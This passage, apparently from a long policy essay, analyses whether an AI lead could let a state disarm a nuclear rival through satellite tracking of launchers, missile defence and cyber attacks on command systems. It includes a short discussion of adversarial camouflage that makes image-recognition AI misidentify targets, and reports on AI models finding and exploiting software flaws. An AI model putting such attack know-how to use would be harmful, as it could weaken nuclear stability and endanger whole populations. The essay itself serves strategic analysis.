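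The software would also have to be extremely accurate. Fetter and Sankaran cite an estimate that a program which mistook 0.01 percent of other vehicles for launchers could produce about 100 false targets for every real one, which implies about a million other vehicles per launcher. At that ratio, a search for China's 132 launchers would produce about 13,200 false targets, several times the number of warheads in the American stockpile.

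An attacker could reduce this number by looking only at heavy trucks within reach of a garrison. With enough satellites, it could avoid searching altogether. It knows where the garrisons are, so it could identify each launcher once, at the gate, and track it continuously from there.

The US Air Force trained a target-recognition program on images of a single missile, seen at a slant. Fetter and Sankaran report that when testers showed it several missiles from almost directly above, it was right about 25 percent of the time but estimated its success rate at 90 percent. The program was primitive by today's standards, and a much better AI could probably handle a new camera angle. Preparing it for tricks that the rival had never used in peacetime would be harder.

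The Patriot missile defence system ran into a similar problem in the 1991 Gulf War, when incoming missiles broke up as they fell and the debris confused it. Engineers had to change its software eleven times before it worked against these missiles. An advanced AI might write such changes in minutes, but it would first have to see what had gone wrong. In a disarming first strike, the attacker would learn of its mistake only when the surviving launchers fired.

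### Watching a whole country from space

The American political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press gave the modern version of the argument that technology is making nuclear forces easier to destroy. In *The New Era of Counterforce*, a summary of their 2017 work, Lieber writes that states have protected their weapons since the start of the nuclear age mainly by hardening and concealing them. He and Press argue that more accurate weapons have undercut hardening, and that a revolution in remote sensing has undercut concealment. They think this helps explain why nuclear powers kept competing for military advantage. If second-strike forces were never permanently safe, an arms race made more sense than Jervis's view of nuclear weapons implies.

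Sensing has improved, but it isn't yet constant. Satellite cameras need daylight and fairly clear skies, and Fetter and Sankaran say these conditions hold over land about 30 percent of the time. They checked a year of weather records for two submarine bases and two bomber bases in the United States and found that a satellite could have photographed all four at once in only 64 of 8,760 hours. An attacker can choose a clear day, as Pimpale points out, but it might have to wait a long time for clear skies over every part of Russia or China where launchers could be.

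Radar has neither limitation. Synthetic aperture radar builds a detailed picture of the ground from echoes collected as the satellite moves. Another kind of radar detects moving vehicles by the slight change they cause in the echo's frequency. In 2007 the US Congressional Budget Office studied a system of 21 large satellites that could do both. Fetter and Sankaran report that it would have cost $66 billion to $95 billion to build and run for 20 years, and could have taken detailed pictures of a given place only 20 to 40 percent of the time. Raising that to 75 percent would have taken 88 satellites, at roughly $1 billion for each extra one. Even then, about 33 of China's 132 long-range launchers would be out of view at any moment.

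MacDonald's *Hide and Seek*, a 2021 doctoral thesis at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, contains the most thorough model in this field. MacDonald designed several constellations of radar satellites and ran many randomised simulations of how often each would detect a launcher. He then calculated how large an area each launcher might be in and how many warheads the attacker would need to cover it, much as in the table above. He modelled attacks on an opponent as strong as the attacker and on a weaker one. Successful tracking took 50 or more satellites, depending on the conditions, and cost a few hundred billion dollars in total. The United States or China could afford that, but MacDonald concluded that cheap countermeasures would defeat the system.

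Radar satellites have become much smaller since the 2007 study. The Finnish company ICEYE builds some that weigh 85 kilograms and cost $5 million to $10 million each. But according to Fetter and Sankaran, each can survey only about a hundredth of the area per orbit that one of the large ones could. It would take around 100 of them, costing $500 million to $1 billion, to cover as much area as one large satellite. So the price of surveying a given area has fallen by half at most, without adjusting for inflation. The main advantage of the small satellites is that there can be many more of them, so one passes overhead more often.

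Pimpale considers mobile launchers the easiest part of a rival's hidden force to find. He thinks a state without any AI advantage could already build a satellite constellation that continuously tracks trucks across an entire country. The United States plans to start launching satellites in 2028 to replace an older radar aircraft that could detect moving vehicles.

An AI lead could make such a system cheaper. If doubling the number of satellites halves the time between sightings, it cuts the area a launcher could have reached to a quarter. Software that ruled out three-quarters of the area would do the same, so an attacker that needed 50 satellites might manage with about 25. This is a rough estimate, since software can't replace a satellite that would have seen a launcher enter a tunnel. But it suggests that the leading state could get a useful system sooner by improving its analysis than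 by waiting for all its satellites.

Even if satellites lost track of launchers on the road, they could still show crews preparing to leave their garrisons. Fetter and Sankaran worry that a state that saw these preparations, and believed war was coming, might strike before the launchers got out.

### Cheap ways to hide a launcher

In *Tracking Chinese Strategic Mobile Missiles* (2007), Li Bin of Tsinghua University in Beijing reached a conclusion close to MacDonald's. He studied whether a planned American radar system could follow China's DF-31 missiles. He found that the missiles were not certain to survive an attack by the large American arsenal, but he doubted that the radar could track them persistently if China took relatively simple countermeasures. Both studies predate the current generation of AI, so it matters whether each countermeasure would still work against much better analysis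 of the data.

Netting would probably hide mobile launchers from AI better than other countermeasures would. A metal mesh over a road blocks radar the way the mesh in a microwave oven's door blocks microwaves, and a layer of cloth on top blocks cameras. Ukraine has already put mesh over roads to protect them from drones. Better software can't help if a satellite picks up nothing from under the netting. AI might still learn something from the traffic at each end, but if several similar trucks went in and came out, it might not be able to tell which one was the launcher.

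The netting would also reveal where to aim. Pimpale expects a state to cover a few hundred miles of remote government road, since mesh over public roads would block phone signals. If the network were 300 miles (about 480 kilometres) long, and each warhead could destroy launchers across 30 square kilometres, one warhead would reach about six kilometres of road and about 80 could reach all of it. If China put all its launchers there, they would be easier to destroy than in the open. China would need several networks, or enough other hiding places that an attacker couldn't assume the launchers were under the mesh. Pimpale compares the result to the costly shelters the United States considered for its MX missile in the 1980s and then abandoned.

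Decoys would be less reliable, since a leading state's AI might be able to tell them from real launchers. A state could instead disguise the real launchers. Fetter and Sankaran describe a Soviet programme in the 1980s to fit an intercontinental missile into a vehicle that looked like an ordinary articulated lorry and weighed about the same when loaded. Even with the sharpest satellite pictures, an adversary could not have distinguished it from the hundreds of thousands of real lorries on Soviet roads. But a state would need years to develop a missile small enough to fit in such a vehicle, so it would have to start long before a rival left the agreement.

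A launcher crew can also use landlines or very short transmissions to avoid revealing its location by radio. Fetter and Sankaran think a state could cheaply deploy hundreds of fake transmitters for each real one, and generative AI could make the fake messages sound authentic. The defender wouldn't need the world's best AI for that, although a leading state's AI might detect patterns in the fakes that their makers had missed.

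Camouflage might exploit weaknesses in the AI itself. Researchers have found that changes too small for a person to notice can make an image-recognition program misidentify what a picture shows. The same changes often work on other programs, even ones whose inner workings the researchers have never seen. In principle, China could use its own weaker AI to design camouflage that the American one would misidentify. But most of the evidence comes from older image-recognition programs, and researchers have found defences as well as attacks. A defender could not safely rely on this method, but the possibility that it works would give an attacker another reason for doubt.

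Driving faster would help mobile launchers survive, whatever AI the attacker had. The area a launcher can reach in a given time grows with the square of its speed, so going from 60 to 80 kilometres an hour would make that area 78 percent larger. Even if satellites never lost sight of the launcher, it could get further away while the attacker's missile was in flight. But moving more often can make launchers easier to track, because radar designed to detect moving vehicles can lose a truck that stops.

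Finally, the defender could attack the satellites. It could jam their radar with noise, although a jammer gives away its own position. In a crisis it might shoot some of them down and move its launchers through the gaps in coverage. According to Burdette (2025), the conventional wisdom is that attackers have the advantage in space. This is most plausible for a constellation of about 50 satellites, where losing ten would leave serious gaps. A constellation of thousands would be much harder to defeat, and its owner could replace the losses. Fetter and Sankaran note that SpaceX already launches 60 communications satellites at a time and plans to raise this to 400. Shooting down satellites would also be highly provocative, so a defender might not want to do it until it was sure war was coming.

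Pimpale thinks a defender could put most of the low-tech countermeasures in place within a few months. If a leading state's software exposed a rival's launchers soon after the state left the agreement, the rival could be vulnerable until its nets and decoys were ready. It would be vulnerable longest if it hadn't prepared and didn't know its launchers had been found. But the attacker would have to trust new software to locate launchers it had perhaps never tracked in a crisis, and it would still have to deal with the rival's submarines and silos.

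### Why silos are hard to destroy in time

Silos are visible in satellite images, so better tracking would tell an attacker little new. Hardening helps silos survive an attack, but more accurate missiles have made it less effective, and AI might improve accuracy further. Suppose a warhead has a 0.8 chance of destroying a silo, and the attacker aims two at each of China's roughly 100 loaded silos. If each warhead succeeds or fails independently, about four silos will survive on average. If better guidance raises the chance to 0.95, that average falls to about 0.25.

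Having many silos also protects a country's missiles, because attacking them all uses up warheads. Russia has 126 silos. China has at least 350, according to a Pentagon report that the Arms Control Association describes, though Kristensen and Korda estimate about 340. An American attack with two warheads on each of these silos would take at least 952 warheads, more than half of those now deployed. In a 2006 article that Pimpale summarises, Lieber and Press counted 799 fixed targets in Russia alone, including airfields and garrisons, and calculated that the United States would need 2,890 warheads to destroy them. More accurate missiles could reduce that number. AI could also save warheads by working out which of China's silos are empty, perhaps from years of images of maintenance crews. But if it wrongly labelled a loaded silo as empty, the attacker would not strike that missile.

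Hardness and numbers might both fail to protect silo-based missiles from a leading state with very accurate missiles. The main protection would then be launch on warning, which means firing the missiles before the attacker's warheads arrive. The missiles wouldn't need to be hidden or able to survive a hit, because they would already have left their silos.

### How launch on warning works

To launch on warning, a state has to complete several steps in order. Infrared satellites detect the hot exhaust of the attacker's missiles. Computers and officers pass the information to the country's leaders, who have to judge whether the attack is real, who launched it and what it is aimed at. If the leaders decide to retaliate, they send an order with the necessary codes. The crews check the order and launch the missiles, which have to fly far enough from the silos to escape the explosions.

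An intercontinental missile takes about 30 minutes to fly between the United States and either Russia or China. If China's satellites can alert a command centre within four minutes of a launch, China has about 26 minutes left before impact. That may be enough time to respond, since Lieber and Press assumed that Russian leaders would need at least 15 minutes to take in the information and decide what to do.

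Leaders who wanted a second kind of sensor to confirm the attack would have less time. Ground-based radars can't detect a missile until it rises above the horizon, and the first American warning radars, which began operating in 1961, gave only about 15 minutes' notice. If China's radars gave the same notice and its leaders waited for them, they would have roughly 15 minutes to decide, send the order and get the missiles out, which would be too little time by Lieber and Press's estimate.

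A leading state that knew the exact position of every silo would still have to stop its rival from launching on warning, either by making its attack arrive sooner or by slowing down the response. Pimpale notes that missiles fired from submarines near the coast could reach inland targets in under ten minutes. Submarines can already do this, so he considers defeating launch on warning the part of a first strike that depends least on AI. AI could help more with a cyber attack on the warning sensors, if the attacker could be sure it would work. A large attack from the sea would need more submarines on patrol than usual, and Pimpale thinks any leak during months of preparation would probably make the rival raise its alert level.

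It is less clear whether leaders would launch on warning. American policy allows it but doesn't require it. In 1981 the Reagan administration directed that Soviet planners be left with "strong uncertainty" about how the United States would respond. In 1997 a White House official said the policy was to confirm detonations before retaliating. The Soviet Union generally planned to absorb an attack first, because it trusted its silos and mobile launchers to survive. Russia now seems to be moving towards launch on warning. A policy Vladimir Putin announced in 2024 allows nuclear use once Russia has reliable information that a massive air and space attack has crossed its border.

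An attacker would have to plan for a launch even if it thought one unlikely. If it saw only a 20 percent chance that China would fire in time, it would still be risking the escape of about 100 missiles at once. If AI made mobile launchers easier to find, Russia and China would have more reason to rely on launching their silo missiles on warning of an attack, despite the danger of a false alarm.

China has been building the forces to launch its silo-based missiles before incoming warheads explode. The Pentagon counts 350 new Chinese silos, including 30 at older missile fields. The new silos that China has loaded hold solid-fuel DF-31 missiles, which crews don't have to fuel before launch. The Pentagon has also reported that China has tested firing several silo-based missiles in quick succession. Pimpale adds that China has a set of large radars, as well as satellites that are probably for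 early warning, and quotes a Chinese military document that allows retaliation before enemy warheads have exploded.

A small group of missile-warning satellites would be an obvious target for an attacker. Russia has six of the ten it plans. Fetter and Sankaran expect that states will be able to replace such small groups with large constellations in low orbit, either by building dedicated satellites or adding infrared sensors to commercial ones. Small satellites with uncooled infrared cameras have already detected rocket exhaust. A threatened state could therefore protect its silo-based missiles with the same kind of cheap satellites that expose its mobile launchers. If the warning worked and its leaders decided to launch in time, the attacker's missile defences would have to stop most of the silo force, rather than the few missiles that survived a first strike.

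## Could AI make missile defence strong enough to stop the surviving missiles?

A leading state's defences might face one or two missiles that its first strike had missed, or about 100 from China's loaded silos if China launched them in time. The United States has spent more than $400 billion since 1957 on defences against ballistic missiles. *Strategic Ballistic Missile Defense* (2025), a study by the American Physical Society, concludes that no system has proved effective against a realistic attack by long-range missiles, and that American defences will probably stay weak for 15 years. The study covers only North Korea's missiles, and Russia's and China's would be harder to stop. However, a state with a large AI lead might improve its defences faster than the study predicts.

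### The three phases of flight

A long-range missile's engines burn for three to five minutes. During this boost phase, satellites can easily see the exhaust, and a hit can stop the missile before it releases its warheads and decoys. But according to the American Physical Society, an interceptor fired from land, sea or air would typically have to start within about 500 kilometres of where it would hit the missile, leave less than a minute after sensors detected the launch, and fly at 5 kilometres a second or more. Ships and allied bases are too far from most Russian and Chinese silos for that, so the interceptors would have to be in orbit.

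In the midcourse phase, the warheads coast through space for 20 to 30 minutes, which may leave time for more than one attempt to intercept them. The main American system, Ground-based Midcourse Defense, works in this phase. It has 44 interceptors in Alaska and California, each carrying a "kill vehicle" that destroys a warhead by steering into it. The interceptors have hit their targets in 11 of 20 tests since 1999. In every successful test, the testers had chosen a time when the sun would light the target brightly, and they have never tried the system against several missiles at once.

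The warheads then fall back through the atmosphere in the terminal phase. Frederick Lamb, the physicist who chaired the study, writes in *The Golden Dome Proposal* (2026) that this phase lasts only about 30 seconds. An interceptor has to start close to the warhead's target to arrive in time, so each battery can protect a city or a military base but not a whole region.

### Why decoys are cheap in space

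In space, a balloon follows the same path as a warhead because there is no air to slow it. A warhead is only about a metre long, and a balloon of metal-coated plastic can look like one to radar and infrared sensors. The rival can also hide the warhead inside a balloon, or vary the shape, temperature and spin of the objects so that the defender doesn't know what a warhead should look like. The kill vehicle's sensor first detects these objects as points of light, about a minute before interception, and can't make out their shapes until the last few seconds. Air slows light decoys much more than warheads, but it separates them only in the final ten seconds or so of the warhead's flight.

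Suppose a rival launches 100 warheads without decoys, and the leading state fires four interceptors at each. If each interceptor has an independent 50 percent chance of a hit, close to the American test record, the average number of warheads that get through is

100 × 0.5⁴ ≈ 6.

This defence takes 400 interceptors, four for each of 100 warheads. If each warhead travels with nine decoys that the defender can't tell from it, the defender has to shoot at 1,000 objects, which takes 4,000 interceptors. At four per object, the 44 American interceptors could engage 11 objects, enough for one warhead and its nine decoys.

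As with attacks on submarines, the interceptors' chances of success may not be independent. If all four shared a design flaw, firing more of the same kind wouldn't help.

### Why orbiting interceptors must be numerous

Interceptors in orbit could hit missiles before they released any decoys, but an interceptor in low orbit can't stay above one place. TWZ's *7,800 Interceptors In Space At Core Of $1.2 Trillion Golden Dome Cost* describes a Congressional Budget Office design for stopping ten missiles launched together. The design calls for two interceptors within reach of each missile, or 20 in all. The United States would need 7,800 in orbit to maintain that coverage at all times, so only about one in 390 would be within reach at any given moment.

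The American Physical Society made its own estimates for North Korean missiles, assuming one interceptor for each missile and leaving Alaska and some northern cities undefended.

| Missiles launched together | Interceptors needed if they fire automatically | Interceptors needed with 30 seconds to decide |
|---|---|---|
| 1 liquid-fuel | 400 | 500 |
| 10 liquid-fuel | 4,000 | 5,500 |
| 1 solid-fuel | 1,600 | 3,600 |
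| 10 solid-fuel | 16,000 | 36,000 |

The liquid-fuel missile burns for up to 289 seconds and the solid-fuel one for about 170. An interceptor with half the flight time can reach about half as far and so cover about a quarter of the area, which means the defence needs about four times as many interceptors. *The "Golden Dome"*, a talk to the society in April 2026, gives slightly higher numbers for solid-fuel missiles: with 30 seconds to decide, the defence needs 4,000 interceptors for one missile and 40,000 for ten.

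If 100 of the solid-fuel missiles in China's new silos were launched together, the United States would need between 160,000 and 360,000 interceptors, according to the table. The true number might be lower, because the silo fields are far apart and different interceptors could reach the missiles from each field.

Missiles would be much easier to stop if they were launched at intervals instead of all at once. The satellites' movement brings new interceptors over the launch area in about 200 seconds, so a constellation that could stop one missile could stop a series of missiles spaced further apart than that. A rival with working communications could avoid this by launching its missiles together, but one whose command system was in disorder might be unable to.

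### Golden Dome

The United States has already started work on interceptors in orbit. In January 2025 President Trump ordered a defence, now called Golden Dome, against missile attacks from all adversaries, including Russia and China. Michigan Public's *Trump's proposed 'Golden Dome' estimated to cost $1.2 trillion* (2026) reports that he expected it to be fully operational before his term ends in January 2029.

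The military's current plan is more modest. General Michael Guetlein, who runs the programme, said in September 2026 that its priority was to stop a surprise attack on the country's leaders or an attack by a "rogue nation". According to the Arms Control Association's *Golden Dome to Defend Against Decapitation, Rogue Attacks* (2026), the first stage would connect existing systems by 2028, and the second would add newer technology, such as directed-energy weapons, by 2035. Twelve companies have passed ground tests for the orbital interceptors, but flight tests don't begin until 2027.

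Guetlein puts the cost at $185 billion over ten years. CBO estimates that a system broadly meeting Trump's order would cost about $1.2 trillion over 20 years, about 60 percent of it for interceptors in orbit. The Pentagon refused to brief CBO on its plans, so the two figures may be for quite different systems. Even the more expensive system CBO priced could not fully stop a large Russian or Chinese attack, and CBO thinks either country could overwhelm it with existing missiles.

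Funding is also uncertain. In November, the Republican-led Senate Appropriations Committee proposed a deep cut to the Golden Dome request (Lawrence, 2026, *Appropriators slash Trump's $17B Golden Dome request in draft bill*). The programme's deputy director, Marcia Holmes, argued that month that work was continuing with money already committed (DefenseScoop, 2026, *CR not slowing Golden Dome progress, deputy director argues*).

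If the United States left an AI agreement in the next year or two, it would therefore start with its 44 existing interceptors, some shorter-range systems and a set of prototypes. China would start with less. The American Physical Society judges that Russian and Chinese missile defences have little strategic relevance today.

### What better software could do

A leading state could make its earliest improvements in tracking, discrimination (telling warheads from decoys) and battle management (choosing which interceptor to fire at which object, and when), because these depend heavily on software. Golden Dome's first large tests focused on this kind of software and on the links between sensors and weapons (DefenseScoop, *Initial Golden Dome tests focused on C2, software*, 2026).

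If the leading state let an AI fire without waiting 30 seconds for a person to decide, it could defend against one solid-fuel missile with 1,600 orbiting interceptors instead of 3,600. A government might accept automatic interception more readily than automatic nuclear retaliation, because a false alarm would waste interceptors or perhaps destroy a civilian rocket, but would not kill millions of people.

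Better battle management could also reduce the number of ground-based interceptors needed. Instead of firing four at once, the defender could fire one, check the result and fire again only after a miss. If each shot had a 50 percent chance of hitting and the defender fired at most four, it would use 1.9 interceptors per target on average. The 100 warheads without decoys would then take about 190 interceptors instead of 400. However, the United States has never tested its midcourse system in this way, and the system doesn't seem to have sensors that can reliably confirm that a warhead is destroyed. AI could interpret data from the existing sensors better, but the system might still need new ones.

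AI would help most by distinguishing warheads from decoys. If it identified all nine decoys around each of the 100 warheads, the defence would again need 400 interceptors instead of 4,000. But if it mistook five of the warheads for decoys, the defence would not fire at them, and they would reach their targets along with the six that the interceptors missed.

Winter-Levy doubts that AI would have the data it needs to tell warheads from decoys. On 80,000 Hours, he pointed out that rivals have strong reasons to hide how their decoys look and behave, and that they could stage misleading missile tests to corrupt the data an AI learns from. A leading state could train its AI on simulated decoys instead, but it would have to guess the rivals' designs. If a warhead inside a balloon looked exactly like an empty balloon to every sensor, no program could tell them apart. Small differences in temperature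 or spin might reveal the warhead if high-frequency radars and infrared sensors watched it for long enough, but the leading state would have to build more of those sensors and put them in the right places.

### The cost-exchange ratio

Most of the remaining improvements need factories and rockets, and whether they are worth the money depends on the cost-exchange ratio. The ratio is the defender's cost of neutralising one more enemy weapon, divided by the cost of that weapon. In Pimpale's example, stopping a $1 million missile takes a $10 million interceptor. At that ratio of 10 to 1, the attacker can add missiles more cheaply than the defender can stop them.

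Pimpale argues that AI could reverse this. In his example, more interceptors would be a good investment if the leading state's interceptors fell from $10 million to $100,000 each while its rival's missiles still cost $1 million. That would be a 99 percent reduction, but he expects AI to reduce the cost of military hardware by only about 90 percent, which would make an interceptor cost the same as a missile.

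For interceptors in orbit, the ratio of the defender's costs to the attacker's is far higher than 10 to 1. The American Physical Society estimates that another long-range missile costs about $20 million and that the defender would have to spend roughly 1,000 times as much to match it. CBO's newer figures give a similar ratio. At $22 million each, 7,800 interceptors cost about $172 billion, or $17 billion for each of the ten missiles they could stop, which is about 860 times the price of a missile. If the interceptors cost 90 percent less, the ratio would be 86 to 1. If each missile also cost $200 million, including its silo and warheads, the ratio would still be about 9 to 1. Cheaper launches would make little further difference, because CBO already assumes launch costs below today's, and these are less than 5 percent of the total.

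Ground-based interceptors have a better chance of reversing the ratio, because a much larger share of them can be in range of a warhead. The American ones cost about $70 million each. The table shows the cost of stopping one more $20 million missile that carries a single warhead and nine decoys, assuming the same 50 percent chance that each shot hits.

| Assumptions | Average interceptors fired | Cost | Cost-exchange ratio |
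|---|---|---|---|
| Current price, decoys not identified | 40 | $2.8 billion | 140 to 1 |
| Interceptors 90 percent cheaper | 40 | $280 million | 14 to 1 |
| Also, AI identifies every decoy | 4 | $28 million | 1.4 to 1 |
| Also, the defender stops after a hit | 1.9 | $13 million | 0.7 to 1 |

Pimpale could therefore be right about ground-based interceptors, but only if AI both solved discrimination and cut costs. Even then, a missile with four warheads would bring the ratio back to about 2.6 to 1. In his favour, small production runs make interceptors very expensive. The next American model will cost more than $500 million each because the Pentagon plans to spread an $18 billion programme over just 31. A state that built thousands would pay much less for each.

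The cost-exchange ratio is also more relevant to a long arms race than to a short AI lead. Russia and China have already paid for their missiles, so the leading state would need defences against those before the price of one more missile mattered. But if AI had made it much richer than its rivals, it might be willing to spend $10 for every $1 they spent. If it meant to exploit its lead within about five years, it could also save money by not replacing its orbiting interceptors, which last only about that long.

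### Thousands of interceptors for each missile

Amadori and colleagues quote Aschenbrenner's claim that robot factories could build thousands of interceptors for each enemy missile. In orbit, that is about the minimum needed, since the American Physical Society estimates that a defence would require between 1,600 and 3,600 interceptors for each solid-fuel missile. Thousands of interceptors on the ground would provide a stronger defence. With 1,000 for each missile, the defender could fire four at each of 250 objects, so the rival would need hundreds of convincing decoys on every missile to exhaust them.

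Launching the orbital interceptors may be less of an obstacle than it seems. Each would weigh about 600 kilograms with its supporting equipment, so the 36,000 needed to stop ten solid-fuel missiles would weigh 21,600 tonnes. That is about seven times the weight of the 12,000 communications satellites in SpaceX's Starlink plan. If SpaceX's Starship rocket could carry 100 tonnes, as the company intends, launching them would take 216 flights. Stopping 100 missiles would require more than 2,000 flights. Nothing in physics rules this out, but the leading state would first have to build the robot factories while it still had its lead.

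Aschenbrenner also mentions Israel's defence against Iranian missiles as a sign of what better sensors and targeting could achieve. In the April 2024 attack, about 60 Iranian ballistic missiles kept flying towards their targets after the others failed, and the defenders stopped 60 to 80 percent of them. That was a success against conventional warheads, but a similar rate against 60 nuclear ones would let 12 to 24 through. The defenders also had advance warning from Iran. Intercontinental warheads are more than twice as fast as the Iranian missiles and can travel through space with decoys. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Golden Dome* rejects the Israeli record as evidence that an American shield would work.

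### How a rival could get through

The leading state's rival could respond before the defence improved. Winter-Levy thinks the side launching the missiles keeps large advantages. It can fire from unexpected directions, use hypersonic weapons that manoeuvre in flight, launch many missiles and decoys together, or attack the defences directly. Winter-Levy recommends the work of Laura Grego, a physicist at the Union of Concerned Scientists who co-chaired the American Physical Society's study, on how the contest between missiles and defences might develop.

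It could also block the defence's radars with a nuclear explosion in space. A one-megaton explosion at an altitude of 400 kilometres would create a cloud of charged gas more than 400 kilometres across, and the radars that American interceptors rely on for tracking could not follow objects behind it. Higher-frequency radars might still see through parts of the cloud but would have more trouble separating warheads from decoys.

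Only a few orbiting interceptors are within reach of a launch site at any one time, so a rival could open a brief gap in the defence by disabling just those. It could also use anti-satellite weapons against the constellation while the leading state was still assembling it. In *Nothing New Under the Golden Dome*, Stein, Lewis and Lair (2026) call such a system an "expensive yet brittle defense" and say that Russia and China could easily develop effective countermeasures.

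Many of these methods don't depend on advanced AI, and both countries have worked for decades on ways to defeat missile defences. But several of the methods require a large force that can act together. After a first strike, a few crews cut off from their commanders would struggle to launch at the same moment, or to time an explosion in space so that other missiles could follow it.

### Missile defence after a first strike

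A first strike would leave the defence far fewer objects to shoot at. Suppose the leading state has 400 ground-based interceptors and cannot identify decoys. If all 100 warheads arrive with nine decoys each, it can fire at only 400 of the 1,000 objects. It destroys about 20 warheads on average, and 80 get through. If a first strike has already destroyed 90 of the warheads, the state can fire four interceptors at each of the remaining 100 objects. An average of 0.6 warheads get through, and the chance that none do is

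(1 − 0.5⁴)¹⁰ ≈ 0.52.

The first strike turns a hopeless defence into one that stops all the remaining warheads about half the time. That would appeal to a government that wants to limit damage, but it is far from enough for a decisive advantage if the prospect of a single warhead getting through would deter the state. If AI also identified the decoys, the state could fire 40 interceptors at each warhead. Chance misses would then hardly matter, and the main danger would be a flaw that affected every interceptor.

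Orbiting interceptors could also help with the first strike itself. The American Physical Society notes that they would make powerful anti-satellite weapons, perhaps able to reach satellites in the highest commonly used orbits. A leading state might use some of them against its rival's missile-warning satellites, making it harder for the rival to launch its silo-based missiles before they were hit. But the rival could watch thousands of interceptors going into orbit and would have a strong reason to act before they were ready.

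The missiles left after a first strike might also be the hardest to intercept. Submarines are the most likely to survive, and they can fire from places the defender doesn't expect. Existing American interceptors and radars mainly cover missiles coming from the north. If a single Russian submarine fired 64 warheads, each with nine decoys, the defender would face 640 objects, and 400 interceptors would be too few to fire even one at each.

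### Weapons that avoid missile defence

Even a perfect defence against ballistic missiles would leave other ways to deliver a nuclear weapon. Russia has developed Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that can supposedly travel thousands of miles to a target on the coast, and Burevestnik, a nuclear-powered cruise missile. Vladimir Putin presented both as answers to American missile defences. In 2021 China reportedly tested a gliding weapon that entered an orbital trajectory before coming down. Either country could also fire short-range missiles from ships near the American coast. Winter-Levy adds that a state could smuggle small nuclear devices into an enemy's territory, much as Ukraine smuggled drones into Russia to attack its airfields.

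These weapons are vulnerable too. A submarine that has to carry an underwater weapon towards its target must survive long enough to launch it. Cruise missiles are slower than ballistic missiles and easier to shoot down, and all those Iran fired at Israel in April 2024 either failed or were intercepted. A government that smuggled a bomb into another country would not have direct control of it for months, and the bomb's discovery could start the war it was meant to prevent.

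But the leading state would need different equipment against each of them. To be safe from retaliation, it would have to watch the sea approaches to its ports, the air close to the ground and the cargo crossing its borders, as well as space. A torpedo that took two days to arrive could still destroy a port city unless the leading state used that time to find it or to make the rival's government call it off.

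## Could AI-enabled cyber attack prevent an order to retaliate?

A leading state wouldn't have to find or intercept a missile if the missile's crew never received the order to fire it. A cyber attack on the rival's command system might need the least new equipment, because the main weapon would be software. But it is the hardest kind of attack to assess from outside, because nobody can tell from public information how many flaws a secret Russian or Chinese network contains.

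### From warning to launch

Nuclear weapons deter only if their owner can order their use, as Lindsay points out in *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Weapons* (2019). A state must therefore connect its warning satellites, leaders, commanders and weapons. Lalwani said on 80,000 Hours that the United States uses more than 150 systems to do this. In an attack, these systems mainly warn leaders, help them decide how to respond, transmit their orders and carry those orders out. Each of these functions has backups.

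The United States watches for missiles with infrared satellites and ground-based radars, and other sensors detect nuclear explosions. Because these sensors work in different ways, a fault in the satellites wouldn't disable the radars. If all of them failed, the United States would lose the option of launching on warning, but it could still retaliate with whatever survived the attack.

Leaders also need somewhere to receive information, consult and give an order. Some command bunkers lie about 700 metres underground, deep enough to survive a direct hit from a large nuclear weapon. Command posts aboard aircraft can stay below the horizon of an enemy's radar. Winter-Levy thinks AI might help an attacker track mobile command posts on land and aim at airborne ones. It would help little against the deepest bunkers, which are hard to destroy even when an attacker knows exactly where they are.

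Governments can send the order through several radio systems, on the ground and in space, that use different frequencies and software. Suppose an order can reach a submarine by four routes and an attacker has a 0.9 chance of blocking each one. If the chances are independent, its chance of blocking all four is

0.9⁴ ≈ 0.66,

so the order gets through about one time in three. To block it 99 percent of the time, the attacker would need a chance of about 0.9975 against each route. But if all four relied on the same software, a single flaw might close them all. Four routes that differ are therefore much safer than four copies of one.

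Finally, the crews have to check the order and launch. Winter-Levy notes that some backup systems may not use digital technology. Old or analogue equipment is hard for an attacker to reach through a network, though its owner can't repair it with a software update.

The Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* explains that American doctrine separates nuclear command and control, the president's exercise of authority over nuclear operations, from the systems that carry it out. A cyber attack can disable those systems but can't remove the president's authority, so an order that arrives over a backup radio is as valid as one that arrives over the main network.

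Modernisation could make these systems less separate. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) describes an American plan to connect sensors and forces across the military and use AI to analyse the sensor data and other reports. One of the plan's five priorities is to bring nuclear command into the same network. That might give leaders better information sooner, but it could also give an attacker more ways in. Schneider (2026), in *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Stability*, argues that the structure of a network largely determines whether a cyber attack on it is feasible. Sending most information through a few central points makes a network more efficient, but it can also create incentives for deliberate nuclear escalation, because an attacker could gain so much by disabling one of those points.

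### What AI can already do

Satellites, underwater drones and interceptors need factories and rockets, whereas a cyber weapon needs data centres, skilled staff and intelligence about the target. A state racing ahead in AI would already have the data centres. AI companies also train their models to write software, and models that write software well tend to be good at finding flaws in it. A leading state could therefore start using a better model against foreign networks soon after training it.

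The UK's AI Security Institute measures AI's hacking ability by time horizon, which is roughly the length of task a model can complete, counted in the time a human expert would need. According to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model*, the institute estimated in November 2025 that this length was doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 it had revised the estimate to 4.7 months. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then went well beyond the faster trend. If the time horizon doubled every 4.7 months, a state with an 11-month lead would have models that could complete hacking tasks about five times as long as its rival's could.

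Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to selected organisations in April 2026. CSIS's *Beyond Autonomous Attacks* reports that the model had found and exploited previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser on its own. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviews the public evidence and separates finding a flaw from turning a known flaw into a working attack (exploitation). On an index of about 15 tests, mostly of exploitation, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a plausible range of three to 13 months. This one release therefore beat the trend by about as much as the average gap between American and Chinese models.

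The evidence on finding flaws is less clear. In May, 21 organisations recorded 262 percent more serious flaws than their 2025 baseline, but companies had also started spending much more on the search, with up to $100 million in credits from Anthropic. In curl, one of the world's most heavily audited code libraries, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026) reports that in May skilled people still had to direct such models and check their work. Anthropic released the modestly stronger Mythos 5 in June, so these results are a minimum for what AI can do now.

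None of this shows that AI could disable a nuclear command system. Most of the tests use public software, or simulated networks in which the testers deliberately left a path for an attacker to find. Someone attacking a nuclear network might have neither the code nor a plan of the system. It is also unclear what the curl result implies for nuclear software, which may have few flaws left if it is small and carefully checked, but may have more if it is secret, because fewer people have examined it.

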